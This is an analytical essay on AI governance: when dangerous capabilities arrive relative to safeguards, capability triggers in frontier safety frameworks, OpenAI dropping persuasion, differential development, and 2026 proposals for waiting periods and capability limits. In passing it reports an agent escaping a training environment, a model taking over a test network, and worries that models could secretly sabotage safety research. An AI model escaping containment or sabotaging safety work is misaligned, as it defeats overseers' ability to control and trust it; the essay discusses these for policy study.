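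Real safeguards often take longer than a year. If each takes two years, as Clymer and colleagues' estimate suggests, and the gap is eight months, the second safeguard will be 16 months late even when the forecast is right. A developer in that position would gain more from adding a second team than from improving its forecast.

### Plans that work in any order

A trigger lets a developer prepare without having to predict which capability will come first. The developer tests each new model for every capability on its list, and when a result is above a stated level, it starts work on a safeguard or puts one into force. OpenAI's "High" level is one such trigger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that a model that reaches this level for biology or chemistry must have stronger security, and must also have protections against misuse if the company releases it. When OpenAI published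 that version of the framework in April 2025, it had not yet specified its response to the "Critical" level. Astra reached that level for hacking less than a year and a half later.

A trigger can also set off a response by many companies. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called on developers, itself among them, to get ready to slow down together once AI starts to build the next generation of AI. Such a plan doesn't require a forecast of when this will happen, but the developers have to agree on what counts as AI building its next generation.

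The trigger must also go off early enough. One way to set the safety margin, the distance between the trigger and the dangerous threshold, is

margin = points gained per year × years needed for the safeguard + largest jump between models

If scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise 14 points a year, a safeguard that takes one year to prepare must be started 20 points before the dangerous threshold, which includes six points for a possible jump. A safeguard that takes two years must be started 34 points before. If the dangerous threshold were at 180, the trigger for the two-year safeguard would be at 146, a level that GPT-5 had already passed in 2025. Work on slow safeguards may therefore need to start now.

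Wide margins also lead developers to restrict models that turn out to be harmless. And triggers don't lengthen the gaps between thresholds. If two thresholds are three months apart and have equal margins, their triggers are three months apart too, so a single team still falls behind unless the margins allow time for both jobs.

The developer also has to act when a trigger is reached. Under xAI's framework, the benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) takes this to mean that a bad test result may not automatically stop a release. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks against practices from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored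 a little over half.

Safeguards that protect against several capabilities reduce the need to know the order. A thief could use a stolen model for hacking, influence campaigns or weapons, so security against theft helps with all of them, whereas screening DNA orders helps only with weapons. Suppose capability A is due in 12 months and B in 15, and the team in the first example could build one shared safeguard instead of two separate ones. If the shared safeguard took 18 months, A would be uncovered for six months and B for three. The total of nine months is the same as for separate safeguards built in the right order, but the team would not have needed to forecast the order.

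### What developers have to forecast

In July 2025, the European Union published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that follow it to forecast their models' risks. They sort each serious risk into tiers, then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other companies. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

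This duty requires companies to forecast dates for each risk separately. They do not have to estimate how the dates are correlated, so even a complete probability distribution for each date would not determine the probability of each order. A company could supply the missing information by estimating, for each pair of risks, which will reach its next tier first and how long the other will take to follow.

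The code also requires companies to review their frameworks at least once a year and consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months. That is too short for planning a safeguard that takes two years, though the date estimates can look further ahead. Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, computing power or stage of development. They must also build safety margins into their risk tiers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

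Outsiders may be unable to check the accuracy of developers' forecasts of when they will reach their own thresholds. The EU's AI Office sees the unredacted frameworks, but under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. The AI Office could therefore build the first real record of how accurate these forecasts are.

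The companies' frameworks mostly set out what happens at a threshold, and no major developer is known to publish probabilities for the order in which it expects to reach them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closest in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which based a policy plan in June 2026 on the expectation that cyber risks would come first, biological risks soon after, and risks from autonomous AI not far behind. Mythos Preview had taken over AISI's small test network by then, so the cyber part of the forecast largely described what had already happened. The forecast doesn't include probabilities or estimate how long the gaps will be, but if the gaps are as short as it implies, governments should prepare for all three risks at once.

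### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

A plan that works in any order can still fail if it leaves out a capability. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, its recent models had already reached "medium" risk on the company's scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI made autonomous replication a research category, meaning that it would study the danger and develop tests for it, but did not do even that for persuasion.

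OpenAI held that persuasion did not fit the framework's purpose. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework covers a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI planned to deal with persuasion instead through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, as described in its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

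This argument has some merit. Many small changes of opinion may add up to great harm without the harm becoming severe at any single moment, so a threshold is hard to set. Restrictions on campaigning also apply however persuasive the model is, so OpenAI can enforce them without forecasting anything. But they cover only OpenAI's own products, and investigators usually find misuse after it has begun, while a test before release could give warning.

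Critics noticed the removal of persuasion immediately. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called its inclusion one of the best things about the first version, because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it. He also thought it was a mistake to defend only against dangers that one can describe in detail. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad of the update overall but objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose).

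Every signatory to the EU code has to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so a signatory that drops persuasion from its own list still has to consider it in Europe.

### Changing the order on purpose

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce danger. The aim is to change the order in which technologies appear, not only to predict it. For example, a vaccine against an engineered virus is much more useful if it is ready before the virus appears than if it comes a year after.

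Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself safer, from defensive technologies, which limit the harm it can do. They also include substitutes, which offer similar benefits at lower risk. For AI, a safety technology might be a better method of monitoring models, a defensive technology might be software that repairs security flaws, and a substitute might be a specialised model that cannot do the dangerous things a general model can.

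Joe Carlsmith applies similar reasoning to AI labour in *AI for AI Safety* (2025). He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can greatly speed up safety research but cannot yet disempower people, given the precautions people have taken. He argues for putting a great deal of AI labour into safety during this period, including making models trustworthy, measuring risks and helping people hold back development where necessary.

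The sweet spot depends on the order in which AI reaches two thresholds and the gap between them. Suppose AI becomes very useful for safety work at 170 points on Epoch's index and could overpower existing precautions at 184 (both figures are invented). If AI gains 14 points a year, the sweet spot lasts one year. Better precautions that raised the second threshold to 191 would extend it to 18 months. Halving the pace of progress instead would extend it to two years, and doing both would extend it to three.

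One objection is that the same abilities can both reduce risk and increase it. A model that can find flaws can be used to repair or exploit them, and a model that can do safety research can probably do much of the research that makes AI more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sees an advantage in this, since the same systems could be among the best defences against badly built or misused AI. But then what matters is how people use the ability, which we can't learn from a forecast of when it will arrive.

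The outcome also depends on whether AI speeds up safeguards as much as it speeds up the dangers. In the earlier example, the team expected A in 12 months and B in 15. If AI doubles the pace of everything, the capabilities arrive after 6 and 7.5 months, each safeguard takes 6 months instead of 12, and the second is 4.5 months late instead of nine. But if half the work on each safeguard consists of steps that AI can't shorten, such as passing a law or training staff, each safeguard takes nine months. The first is then three months late and the second 10.5, both worse than if AI had not sped anything up.

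AI may also help less with safety than companies hope. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". Even with such help, he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project do not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. Carlsmith himself worries that models might secretly sabotage the safety work and that people might be unable to check its quality.

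### Proposals to lengthen the gaps

By late 2026 the heads of two leading developers were proposing to slow AI down. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. His November essay proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a developer trains a much stronger model. During that time, nobody could use the model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

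The proposal would weaken the link from research automation to every later capability. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors, and those successors build theirs, without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

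Lifland estimated how much this would delay two milestones, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much it would delay superintelligence. Both used the AI Futures Project's model, so the estimates are not independent.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
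|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Postponing a training run while other research continues causes even less delay. Lifland's model gives a delay of two or three days for Anthropic's six weeks, though he thinks this is somewhat too low.

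If A and B in the team's example were Lifland's two milestones, the second safeguard would be nine months late without either wait, about eight months late with the 14-day wait, and four to five and a half months late with the longer wait. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

Some critics want development to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control. Six 14-day waits would then delay this by 84 days, even if no progress happened during them. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. Amodei replies to such proposals that a pause is neither feasible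 nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good choices can make the risks very small.

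Also in November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different approach in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They suggest perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

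Such a limit could lengthen gaps by far more than 90 days, because it lasts until the safeguards are ready. However, it applies to general capability, so it would hold back every capability above the limit and not change the order of those below it. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Lifland criticises the related idea of blocking models until their safety catches up. He expects disputes over which models to block, since the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them, and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

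### What if competitors don't follow?

A developer that slows down alone can delay a capability only until its closest rival catches up. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its American rivals and about seven months ahead of the best Chinese models. A 90-day pause by one company could therefore use up its whole lead. If all American companies slowed together, they could gain about seven months before Chinese developers caught up, assuming Chinese developers could keep their pace without American models to learn from. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, so he considers international agreement necessary.

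Competition already affects what companies are willing to do. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and said the competitive disadvantage was real. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

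A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked developers in September to negotiate a joint framework that third parties could verify. Verification would help companies trust each other, since none wants to wait 60 days while a competitor only pretends to wait. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a stated level appears within a jurisdiction. Whoever enforces such a rule needs to know what developers have built internally as well as what they have released.

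### Scoring a forecast that people act on

The chip industry's roadmap helped bring about the order it predicted, but a warning can prevent the order it predicts. Suppose a forecaster gives research automation an 80% chance of arriving before autonomous replication, a government responds by restricting research automation, and replication comes first. The forecast gets a very bad Brier score of 0.64, although it may have been an excellent forecast of what would have happened without the restriction. Cremer and Whittlestone want early warnings to prompt public debate and action, so they could consider it a success when people stop a prediction from coming true.

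Conditional forecasts reduce the problem. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance that research automation comes first at 80% without the restriction and 40% with it, and the chance of the restriction at 30%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 68%. If the government imposes the restriction and replication comes first, the overall forecast has a squared error of 0.46, but the forecast conditional on the restriction has a squared error of only 0.16.

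Metaculus tried this approach in a workshop with the Future of Life Institute in 2023. About 20 experts and forecasters took part, with five or six answering a typical question. Depending on American policy towards computer hardware, they gave a 51% or 68% chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. Only one of these forecasts can be scored, because only one of the policies will happen.

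The difference between the two numbers may not measure the policy's effect either. Governments are more likely to restrict research automation when it seems close, so the restriction could be a sign that research automation was about to come first. To estimate the policy's effect, a forecaster has to imagine the government adopting it for reasons unrelated to how close research automation is, and no record of events will contain that case.

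Waiting periods can make the order depend on how research automation is defined. Suppose a model able to replace a research staff finishes training in March, but a waiting period bars its developer from using it for research until June. In April, another model demonstrates that it can replicate itself. Research automation came before replication if the threshold is a model's ability to do the research, but after it if the threshold is a model actually doing the research.
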